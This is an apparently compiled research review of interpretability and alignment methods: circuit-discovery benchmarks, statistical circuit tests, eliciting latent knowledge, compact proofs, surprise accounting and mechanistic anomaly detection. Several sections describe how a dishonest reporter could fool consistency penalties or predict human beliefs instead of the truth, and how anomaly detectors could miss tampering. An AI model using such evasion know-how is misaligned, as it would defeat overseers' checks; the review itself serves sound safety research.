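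A competition later in 2025 added ten methods from four teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods raised the performance ratio on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from the best baseline's 2.30. Another team kept only edges whose scores had the same sign across resampled training data, and matched or improved on the best distances for several tasks. Its method did much worse than plain EAP on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09 for EAP (lower is better). The results include no scores for the new methods on the model with the known circuit, so the gains are in faithfulness, not in recovering a true mechanism.

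For variables, nonlinear versions of DAS raised accuracy in Llama-3.1 from 75% to about 84% on a city's continent, from 58% to about 70% on its country, and from 63% to about 72% on its language. They did not help with the carry. As Sutter and colleagues pointed out, a flexible map can do the computation itself, so Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the new methods find variables the model uses.

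### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

A different use of compiled networks is to check the tests themselves. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned three common claims about circuits into null hypotheses:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit outperforms the full model with a probability within 0.1 of one half.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores are statistically independent of the full model's. The test shuffles one list of scores many times to see how much dependence arises by chance.
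- Minimality: every edge matters. The test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and records the change in score. Repeating this shows how much an irrelevant edge matters, and a real edge should usually matter more.

A circuit passes if the data do not reject the hypothesis.

| Circuit | Equivalence (how often it outperforms the full model) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
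| Two compiled programs | Pass (identical by design) | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |

It is unclear whether the Python documentation circuit is minimal. The paper's main results list it as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges mattered significantly more than irrelevant ones. In the later-year circuit, about half of the edges could be removed without reducing faithfulness.

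Passing can also reflect a lack of data. The induction test used only 40 passages, and the paper did not measure how often its equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect. Failing the equivalence test is not always serious, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 below the full model's on every prompt would never score higher, so it would fail even though it nearly matches the full model.

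Two easier tests compare a circuit with random ones. The null hypothesis of the sufficiency test is that the circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size can easily lack edges the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, it includes all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

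The other test is whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing random edges. All four discovered circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, and three passed when the edges came from anywhere in the model. But on the two GPT-2 tasks, replacing the circuit's activations with ones from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing the entire model's. This did not happen with zero ablation. The paper concludes that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

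### How much circuits vary

Researchers can also check a discovery method without knowing the true circuit by running it repeatedly on the same model. If two runs return different circuits, at most one can be the true circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated searches with EAP and its variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

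| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Examples redrawn from the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| New examples from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because one of the three tasks, choosing singular or plural verbs, had no paraphrases. Overlap was lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and it also depended on the settings. On the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, switching the replacement from means to paired prompts and combining scores by median instead of sum gave an overlap of only 0.09 with the typical circuit.

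Part of the variation is real. When Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average size, and with EAP's estimates the variation often exceeded the average. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

That threshold is hard to apply to very small circuits. If two circuits have six edges each and differ in only one, their overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. The indirect-object circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on 69–82% of prompts. Because these circuits match the model so poorly, their instability is little evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

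Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the variation from resampling by correcting EAP-IG. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step from the corrupted prompt to the clean one equal weight, even if an activation hardly moves in some of those steps. Suppose the measurement is *a*², and *a* stays at 0 for the first half of the way and then rises steadily to 1. The true effect is 1, but the average gradient is 0.5, so EAP-IG estimates 0.5. The corrected method multiplies each gradient by the change in *a* during that step:

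score = Σₖ ( gradient at step *k* ) · ( *a*ₖ₊₁ − *a*ₖ ).

With enough steps, this gives 1. On four models and three tasks, circuits from different samples overlapped about as much as they did with EAP-IG, and often more.

Circuits still differed between prompt templates when they were estimated more accurately. When Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, split by template, that shared almost no edges. They found template-dependent circuits on the other tasks too. The overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases seems to conflict with this, but that figure leaves out verb agreement and comes from circuits averaged over many prompts. If the model uses different circuits for different wordings, a test on one set of templates can miss a shortcut that the model uses on another. In one case, patching a circuit found on a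 different prompt made the model favor singular verbs when the patch was meant to encourage plural ones.

Some of the apparent variation comes from dividing by a full-model effect close to zero. Wu and colleagues found that this is the usual cause of extreme scores on individual prompts, so the very large percentages in Miller and colleagues' results don't necessarily mean that the circuit failed.

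The verification method in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* avoids sampling error within the ranges it covers and can also guarantee several kinds of minimality. Its theory relies on circuit monotonicity, which roughly means that adding parts to a faithful circuit keeps it faithful. Ordinary circuits often lack this property. For one verb-agreement prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had an error of 27%, while some larger circuits had errors of about 8,000%.

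### Removing a known shortcut

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether a circuit can help remove a shortcut. They trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

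They found the circuit for the classifier's decision, using sparse autoencoder features as nodes. A person then looked at the texts that activated each feature, judged which features were about gender rather than profession, and set those to zero. They checked the result on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender |
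|---|---|---|
| Original | About 62% | About 87% |
| Gender features removed | About 88% | About 54% |
| Gender features removed, then retrained on the same biased data | About 93% | About 52% |
| Trained on balanced data | About 93% | About 49% |

Removing the features nearly eliminated the dependence on gender, and retraining raised accuracy to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. The person choosing the features didn't need balanced examples, but did have to know that gender was irrelevant and recognize it in the features. The method therefore depends on the same kind of declaration as the coin example.

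These results also do not contradict the benchmark's finding that such features are no better than neurons. In the benchmark, researchers already had a variable in mind and used labeled swaps to select the parts that carry it. In the profession experiment, a person had to notice an unwanted variable by reading, and features help with that if they are easier to read than neurons.

### Training models to have small circuits

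The method in OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* falls between building a known circuit and searching an ordinary model. The researchers trained language models on Python code while forcing nearly all weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections, but they didn't choose the algorithms in advance. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its mean activation.

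In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. These few nodes can do the task on their own, and the model fails at it without them. Across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar overall loss.

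Because these circuits are so small, people can trace every connection and do not have to rely on a faithfulness score alone. But a small circuit may still cover only some of the ways a model does a task. Wu and colleagues found that these models still used different circuits for different code templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may be reusing the same few parts for several algorithms. Sparse models also need at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

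### From small models to large ones

Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that cannot find accurate circuits in their small models will not give faithful results in the best language models. Their own results suggest that EAP is an exception. It did poorly on their models, possibly because the gradients were unusually small, but on Llama-3.1 it was among the best methods in the benchmark by circuit-model distance. A method can fail on a built model because of how the model was built, so the failure counts against the method only if its cause would also be present in an ordinary model.

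Success on built models transfers less well to pretrained ones. A built model typically performs one task with one circuit, whereas a pretrained model has backup heads, components that work against the answer, and different circuits for different wordings. Correctly ranking the edges of a single clean circuit does not show that a method can handle any of these. Consistent with this, the compiled circuits passed every statistical test, the two-layer model's circuit passed two of three, and the circuits in GPT-2 small passed none. Model size may not be the only reason the GPT-2 circuits failed, since people found them by hand and may have missed parts.

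Planting a shortcut in the large model would avoid some of these differences. Researchers could fine-tune the model on data with a known false correlation, confirm on balanced data that it relies on the correlation, and count how often a resampling test detects that reliance. They would also need a copy fine-tuned on balanced data to measure how often the test gives a false positive. The detection rate would still apply only to shortcuts like the planted one. A shortcut learned during pretraining could be spread over more components and harder to name.

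## Is a low cost of verification a principled sign of the intended function?

An experimenter has to know what a shortcut is before planting it or resampling the node that carries it. Christiano suggests that the amount of checking might itself be informative. If so, developers could favor the intended function without identifying the alternatives, by preferring the function whose good behavior requires the least checking.

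### What verification cost measures

The cost of verification is the computation needed to establish, to a stated confidence, that a model's outputs satisfy a given relationship. Suppose a model receives 20 bits and only the first three affect its output. Someone who can see this from the wiring can check any claim about the output by trying the 2³ = 8 settings of those bits, while someone who sees only inputs and outputs has to try all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs to be certain.

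Random sampling can take fewer trials than testing every input, but it leaves some doubt. If a model fails on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that *n* random trials contain no failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/ε, so 2,995 clean trials show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Ruling out a failure on even one of the 1,048,576 inputs with the same confidence would take about 3.1 million random trials, three times as many as testing every input once.

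The reduction from 1,048,576 cases to 8 depends on knowing that the other 17 bits have no effect. If no connection leads from them to the output, this is easy to confirm. If they feed into the computation and then cancel out, confirming it may take as much computation as the original problem. Resampling those bits tests this on a sample of cases, so it also takes about 3/ε trials.

A function's running time is the computation needed to produce one answer, and its description length is the number of bits needed to write it down. Each function below takes a 20-bit input, and "scramble" means to mix those bits irreversibly with no known pattern.

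| Function | Claim to verify | Description | Running time | Verification cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the answer in a table of 1,048,576 random bits | At least 500,000 answers are 1 | Long | Short | High (about a million entries) |
| Scramble the input a billion times, then multiply by zero | The output is always 0 | Short | Long | Low (only the last step) |
| Scramble the input once and output 1 if the result matches a fixed pattern | The output is never 1 | Short | Short | High (every input, unless someone finds a pattern) |

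### Shortcuts are also cheap to check

Suppose the right answer is the majority of the first three bits, and the 20th bit always matches it in the training data. It takes eight cases to verify that a model outputs the majority, but only two to verify that another model copies the 20th bit. A developer who chose whichever function took the fewest cases to verify would choose the shortcut of copying the 20th bit, as in the coin example.

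It is hard to verify that the copying model's output is right. This depends on the 20th bit matching the majority, and that match comes from the process that produced the data rather than from anything inside the model, so examining the model more closely cannot verify it. The developer can sample about 3/ε labeled examples, but the result applies only to the source of those examples. Ease of verification can therefore favor the intended function only if the claim being verified is that the output agrees with the truth, and only if verification includes checking that any cue the model uses tracks the truth.

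An image classifier doesn't represent why cows stand on grass, so nobody can trace the connection inside it. Christiano was instead considering models that predict events in the world. Such a model may represent both an event and the evidence of it that a person would see. The path from the event to the evidence is then inside the model, and checking it takes a definite amount of work.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

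Getting such a model to report what it knows is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor receives camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others tamper with the camera and let the diamond disappear. The predictor has to represent the tampering somehow to predict the resulting footage.

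A second output, the reporter, answers questions using the predictor's activations. People train it on cases simple enough that they can be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues analyze what the reporter might learn by supposing that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others.

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into ones humans use. For example, the predictor may have variables for what is at each point in space, and the translator searches them for the diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person would conclude. As before, the two agree wherever the labels are right.

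The report proceeds as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a world where that method produces the human simulator. The world only has to be possible, not likely. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but gives little evidence about how often it would fail in practice.

### Counting bits

In Christiano's earlier illustration, the human simulator takes 1,000 bits to specify and the direct translator takes 10,000. Both also use a world model of *N* bits. Christiano proposed a way for the direct translator to offset its extra 9,000 bits.

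The learner first specifies both question-answering policies and half of the world model, leaving out how humans behave. This costs *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. It then fills in the rest at random, over and over, until the two policies agree on the training questions. Agreement is rare, because the people in the world model have to use language correctly. If only one filling in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ achieves it, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits:

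(*N*/2 + 11,000) + (*N*/2 − 10,000) = *N* + 1,000.

The human simulator alone also takes *N* + 1,000 bits, so this step at best removes the direct translator's disadvantage. To give the translator an advantage, Christiano would add questions that an ordinary labeler gets wrong and a more careful process gets right. Simulating the careful process might take 2,000 bits, bringing the total to *N* + 2,000, and the honest model would then need fewer bits.

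Evan Hubinger worked on the proposal with Christiano and described many problems with it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Most of them arise because the learner can impose any condition on the second stage for the price of describing it. A dishonest model can use this too:

- It can require its world model to be logically consistent, which also saves bits. An honest model can require both consistency and agreement, but the savings may overlap. Suppose consistency saves 50,000 bits, including 4,000 of the 10,000 that agreement would have saved. The honest model then costs *N* + 11,000 − 50,000 − 6,000 = *N* − 45,000 bits, and the dishonest one costs *N* + 1,000 − 50,000 = *N* − 49,000.
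- It can require that one part of each training input predict another part. This may determine most of the world model, including how people use language, and leave little for agreement to save.

The honest model also has to specify which parameters belong to which stage. If this takes more than a negligible number of bits, the honest model uses more bits than it saves. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution to this problem.

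Checking the conditions on every possible input, instead of on the training data, would help with the second attack in the list. But people cannot answer every question, so the learner should require agreement only on questions that a person would understand. A filling in which the human understands nothing (has "rocks for brains", in Hubinger's phrase) then satisfies the condition automatically. Such a human does not fit the training data but makes the condition easy to satisfy. If describing this human takes 100 bits, at least about one filling in 2¹⁰⁰ meets the condition, so imposing it saves at most about 100 bits instead of 10,000. Hubinger considered this problem basically fatal to the approach.

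### Penalties on the reporter

Christiano and colleagues also considered adding penalties to the reporter's training loss. Penalizing description length looks more promising if the human simulator cannot reuse the predictor's model of people. The simulator must then contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms. But if the predictor is detailed enough, those definitions can become longer than the model of human reasoning.

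The report works through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects. The direct translator has to store each object's pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The human simulator stores rules for how objects behave, and the length of these rules grows more slowly.

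A penalty on computation might favor the direct translator because it can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to reason through the human model for every question. A counterexample is that human reasoning may be easy on the training questions. Suppose it always takes a billion steps, and the direct translator has to read one in every thousand of the predictor's variables. Translation takes a thousand steps if the predictor has a million variables, but ten billion if it has 10¹³, and then the penalty favors the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less decisive than the others, because cleverly chosen hard questions might still give direct translation a lasting advantage.

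The human simulator also needs later activations than the direct translator. It needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator can read the diamond's position earlier. This suggests penalizing the reporter for all the computation that produced the activations it reads. However, what a person will believe can be settled before the truth is. Suppose a robber rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can already predict that a person will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops when it can establish either the truth or the person's belief therefore finishes sooner than an honest one.

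ARC later offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups them by the counterexamples that defeat them. Several proposals penalized the number of activations the reporter uses. If the reporter can choose activations as it goes, the rigged camera defeats this penalty too. If it must use the same few activations for every input, even an honest reporter may fail, for example when the predictor stores its knowledge as a list of sentences and each fact's place in the list depends on when the predictor inferred it.

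Another proposal was to drop activations at random and train many reporters on the subsets that remain, in the hope that some would permit translation but not simulation. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that needs far fewer activations than the translator. Suppose translation needs 300 particular activations and simulation needs 5 others. If each activation survives with probability 0.99, 4.9% of subsets permit translation, and 95% of those also permit simulation. About one subset in 400 permits translation but not simulation, and the developer does not know which ones do. If each activation survives with probability 0.9, about two subsets in 100 trillion permit translation at all.

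A penalty on inconsistency compares the reporter's answers across many inputs. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, some actions repeatedly access a particular location in memory, which helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor correctly predicts that these actions lead to tampering 49% of the time and to a successful defense of the diamond 1% of the time. People expect 1% for each. To explain why the diamond looks safe in about half of these cases, the human simulator reports tampering in 25% of all cases and a successful defense in another 25%, but both together in less than 1%. Independent events would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator's answers have no such strange correlation, so penalizing the correlation would favor honesty.

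A dishonest reporter could learn to remove the correlation. To do so, it would need to identify where people's expectations are wrong. A model only twice the size of the human model might be enough for this, without running the full predictor many times. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, cheating this way would still take far less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might give direct translation a large advantage.

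### Short reasons for consistency

An appendix to the same report comes closest to the idea of local reasons. In it, Christiano and colleagues propose looking at why a reporter's answers are consistent, and they treat a reason as a way of verifying that consistency. Running the entire model on many inputs always counts as a reason, but sometimes a much shorter one exists. Suppose one neuron represents that the diamond is in the room at 10 minutes, another represents that it is there at 11 minutes, and a large weight connects them. Checking the weight and the usual range of the two neurons then explains why the answers are consistent.

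As in the example of the dog and the barking, the human simulator's answers need a longer explanation, which includes the footage as a step. If the footage were 20 bits long, the verifier might have to consider up to 1,048,576 recordings, whereas the two neurons have only four combinations if each is either on or off.

Training could therefore favor reporters with short reasons, or with reasons that depend on facts about the predictor and not on facts about the reporter. The report also suggests treating a reason as evidence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the predictor's concepts to human ones. The relevant ratio is

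P( finding this reason | *H* ) / P( finding this reason | a random reporter ).

If only one reporter in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is a correct translator, the ratio must exceed 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ before *H* becomes likely. A reporter that games the consistency checks might do badly on such a test, because its consistency would depend partly on its own calculations about what the training process checks for.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about this approach, but they had no good answer to what reasons are or how to use them. Short reasons are clearly not enough by themselves. A reporter that always says the diamond is in the room gives consistent answers at 10 and 11 minutes, and someone can verify this without looking at the predictor. The labels rule out that reporter, but they don't rule out one that falls back on people's fixed expectations wherever the labels permit it. Honest answers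 can also have long reasons. If the diamond's presence depends on billions of activations in a complicated way, no single weight links the two answers.

Being easy to verify is therefore a principled sign of the intended function only among reporters that fit the labels and satisfy the same varied set of relationships. Even then, it identifies the intended function only if the direct translator has the shortest reasons, which nobody has proved in general.

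### What the impossibility theorem assumes

As described earlier, Friedl and colleagues proved that even perfect labels may produce a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict. They represent the environment as a causal diagram that includes the agent's answer and the reward for it. A variable is latent for the developers if they cannot observe it, and the reward cannot depend directly on latent variables. An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if the agent considers no other value more probable:

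P( *Y* = *y* | observations ) ≥ P( *Y* = *ŷ* | observations ) for every value *ŷ*,

where P stands for the agent's own beliefs. A soccer referee who relies on assistants with 99% accuracy can be honest and still wrong. For a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine *Y*, honest and truthful answers coincide, so developers might hope to train honesty by rewarding the truth. The theorem shows that this can fail if training is indifferent between agents that do equally well, and if pursuing the evaluator's approval outside training leads to very bad results by the standard of truth.

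Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent share the same variables, that every question clearly names one of these variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. They give the evaluator a correct model of the world, so it makes mistakes only because it lacks information.

The theorem assumes shared variables. An honest answer then needs no translation, which removes the difficulty behind Christiano's 10,000 bits. The theorem still holds, so making translation easy does not guarantee honesty. The assumption of indifference matters more for verification cost. A penalty on that cost would make training more likely to produce some capable agents than others, so the theorem would not apply, but the favored agents would not necessarily be the honest ones.

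Mistaken labels make the task harder. Friedl and colleagues' other theorem implies that an honest agent no longer earns the highest reward if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. The penalty would then have to outweigh the evidence from the labels. Christiano and colleagues consider a case where developers would need an error rate of one in a billion to avoid penalizing the honest reporter too much. They suggest looking for the few labels that most influence the reporter and rechecking or discarding them.

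### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) measured the link between explaining a small network and the computation needed to verify its performance. The study turned explanations of transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs, which output the largest of *K* numbers, into proofs of a lower bound on their accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure. A verifier program receives the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. A good explanation makes the bound tight and the computation short. *Evaluating Explanations* also cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

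Suppose the model is meant to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences gives its exact accuracy. A proposed explanation is that the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Using this explanation, a verifier can compare attention scores for the 2,016 pairs of different numbers and check the copying for each of the 64 numbers. If every comparison leaves enough of a margin, these 2,080 checks prove that the model is right on every sequence. If some comparisons fail, the verifier has to count every sequence they might affect as an error, and may prove an accuracy of only 90% for a model that is right 99.9% of the time.

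Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better shortens the proof. They also found that they could use the tightness of the bound to grade how faithful an explanation was. However, they could do little to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights into the models.

The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 terms, each equal to +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are effectively random, their sum is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, a sum of 1, so it fails if the model's margin is 0.5, even though the omitted terms almost never add up to that much. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases.

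A compact proof also depends on the distribution of inputs it covers. If the 20th bit matches the majority on every input in that distribution, a proof with two cases shows that the copying model is 100% accurate. A compact proof is evidence for the intended function only if the distribution includes inputs on which the shortcut fails.

### Surprise accounting

ARC has proposed a way to score explanations that are not proofs. Surprise accounting adds two quantities in bits:

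total = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the outputs, given the explanation.

An event of probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits. If a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions correctly and we have no explanation, each correct answer has a probability of one half, so the total surprise is 1,000 bits. An explanation that adds 50 bits and makes each correct answer 95% likely leaves 74 bits of surprise in the answers, for a total of 124. An explanation that adds 1,200 bits is worse than none, even if it predicts every answer with certainty, because the total is then more than 1,000 bits.

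Nobody has settled how to measure the first term. It could be the length of the explanation, the information the explanation gives about the network's intermediate values, or the computation needed to use it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and only the last resembles verification cost.

Surprise accounting would penalize a shortcut only if the explanation had to derive the match between the cue and the truth from the rest of the model. Otherwise, the explanation can account for all 1,000 matches by stating that the two always match, which takes only a few bits.

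### Estimating without sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in all, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the catastrophe's probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

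ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, concerns a network *M* that receives a context *c* and an input *x*. An estimator *G* receives the network's parameters, an explanation of its structure and the context. Its average squared error has to satisfy

E꜀[ ( *G*(*c*) − Eₓ[*M*(*c*, *x*)] )² ] ≤ ε² · E꜀[ Varₓ[*M*(*c*, *x*)] ].

The right side is the error an experimenter would get from 1/ε² random samples, and *G* may use about as much computation as running the network on that many samples. The explanation can be about as long as the list of parameters. It could simply state the average output if there were no context, but the context requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen cases.

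*G* also has to be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, *G* may not rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough calculation from the structure of a function with 20-bit inputs gives an average output of 0, but 100 random inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, unless the explanation gave grounds for expecting 1 on other inputs.

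The principle does not require *G* to verify the explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that a second algorithm can watch the training process and write the explanation as the network develops. If *G* had to verify the explanation, it would need to be allowed more computation by a factor equal to the number of parameters, or a billion times more for a network with a billion parameters. ARC does not expect that to be feasible, so its current research is about using explanations efficiently, which is a different problem from verifying them efficiently.

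The most complete results concern networks with random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates such a network's average output without running it. The method tracks cumulants, statistics that include the mean, variance and covariance as well as more complicated relationships among several variables. It starts from normally distributed inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

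Tracking only means would fail even in simple cases. If *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, multiplying the means gives 0 for *x* · *x*, but the true average is 1. The method corrects such errors by also tracking higher-order cumulants, as far as the computation allows. In the version ARC outlined in 2025, a network with 1,000 neurons per layer and a budget equal to ten million samples would allow cumulants up to the second order, because 1,000² is below ten million and 1,000³ is above it.

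For wide networks, this gives more accurate estimates than sampling, in theory and in experiments. The theorem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) guarantees accuracy on average over random weights as the width grows, but not for every network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and trained networks to the much harder inductive step. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a network's internals estimate the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling does.

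A network with random weights has neither an intended mechanism nor a shortcut, so these results cannot show whether estimation that uses little compute would distinguish the two. Testing that requires networks with learned structure. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this kind. ARC also hopes to detect when a model performs well on a particular input for the wrong reasons, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. According to the same researcher, nobody has yet turned this goal into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is mostly on hold while ARC works on explaining why models perform well at all.

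## Can two mechanisms that give the same output always be told apart at reasonable cost?

An explanation can account for a model's behavior on average and still not apply to a particular output. In the earlier example with two coins, one model outputs 1 when *a* and *b* are both 1 or when *c* is 1. It outputs 1 on (1, 1, 0) because of the coins and on (0, 1, 1) because of *c*. If we replace *c* with its value from a random training input, the output for (1, 1, 0) never changes, but the output for (0, 1, 1) changes to 0 three quarters of the time.

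That check is easy because we know what to replace. In 2022, Christiano and Mark Xu of ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection for models too complicated for anyone to list their possible mechanisms. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, describes the hope as detecting bad behavior without knowing exactly what it looks like.

### Comparing one output with the usual explanation

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of the diamond in the vault. The developer collects cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, and looks for an explanation of why the model predicts such footage. The explanation has to come from the model's weights and inputs, not just from the fact that training rewarded accurate predictions.

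Suppose the explanation for the footage is that the cameras record light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage looks the same, but the explanation does not cover this case because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The explanation also fails if the robber tampers with the camera, because light from the vault no longer determines the picture.

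Let *f*(*x*) be a measurement of the model's output, such as how safe the diamond looks, and let E[*f*] be its average in training. For a new input *x*\*, the detector estimates how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the causes that make *f* vary in training. An ordinary anomaly detector flags unusual inputs, but this one flags unusual processing, so it can pass a strange input and reject a familiar-looking one.

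All of this requires a definition of "explanation". ARC was working on heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone gives a reason they are not. It suggested causal scrubbing as another possible definition and expected both approaches to run into similar difficulties.

Mechanistic anomaly detection treats whatever happens in the trusted cases as normal. If a model relied on a shortcut throughout those cases, the detector will not report it. The method can therefore catch a model that switches to a different mechanism after training, but not one that learned the wrong mechanism from the start.

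### Checking a single case

Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes two sensors, *A* and *B*, that are 25 cells apart on a diagonal and each fire on 0.1% of steps. A glider, a pattern of five live cells, moves one square diagonally every four steps, so it takes 100 steps to travel from one sensor to the other. If the sensors were independent, *B* would fire exactly 100 steps after *A* on 0.0001% of steps, but it actually does so on 0.01%.

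A rough explanation is that the random starting grid sometimes contains a glider, which crosses both sensors if nothing blocks it. This predicts a rate of about 0.004%, less than half the true rate but 40 times the estimate from chance. We check one occurrence by looking at whether a glider formed and had a clear path. If two separate gliders happened to hit the sensors 100 steps apart, the readings would be the same but the explanation would not apply.

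A realistic explanation would include many causes, and the developer would not know which are bad. The Alignment Research Center suggests assuming only that the bad causes together account for at most a small share ε of the training cases. Any set of causes that explains at least 1 − ε of the training cases might then be the complete set of good causes. The detector flags a new output if at least one such set fails to explain it. The table gives an example with ε = 0.1%, so a set must explain at least 99.9% of the training cases.

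| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases | Share explained by the other causes | New case with this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 5% | Accepted |
| The lock stops a robber | 4.94% | 95.06% | Accepted |
| A guard dog stops a robber | 0.05% | 99.95% | Flagged |
| A robber tampers with the camera | 0.01% | 99.99% | Flagged |

The guard dog case is a false alarm. Lowering ε to 0.02% would remove the false alarm, but a developer can do that only if they are sure that tampering is that rare. The rule also depends on how finely the detector can divide an explanation. Every new input has some property that is rare in training, such as a particular pattern of dust on the lens. If the detector can split "the lock stops a robber" into cases with and without that dust, it can drop the cases with dust and flag an ordinary success. ARC hopes to define the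 parts of an explanation in a way that prevents such splits.

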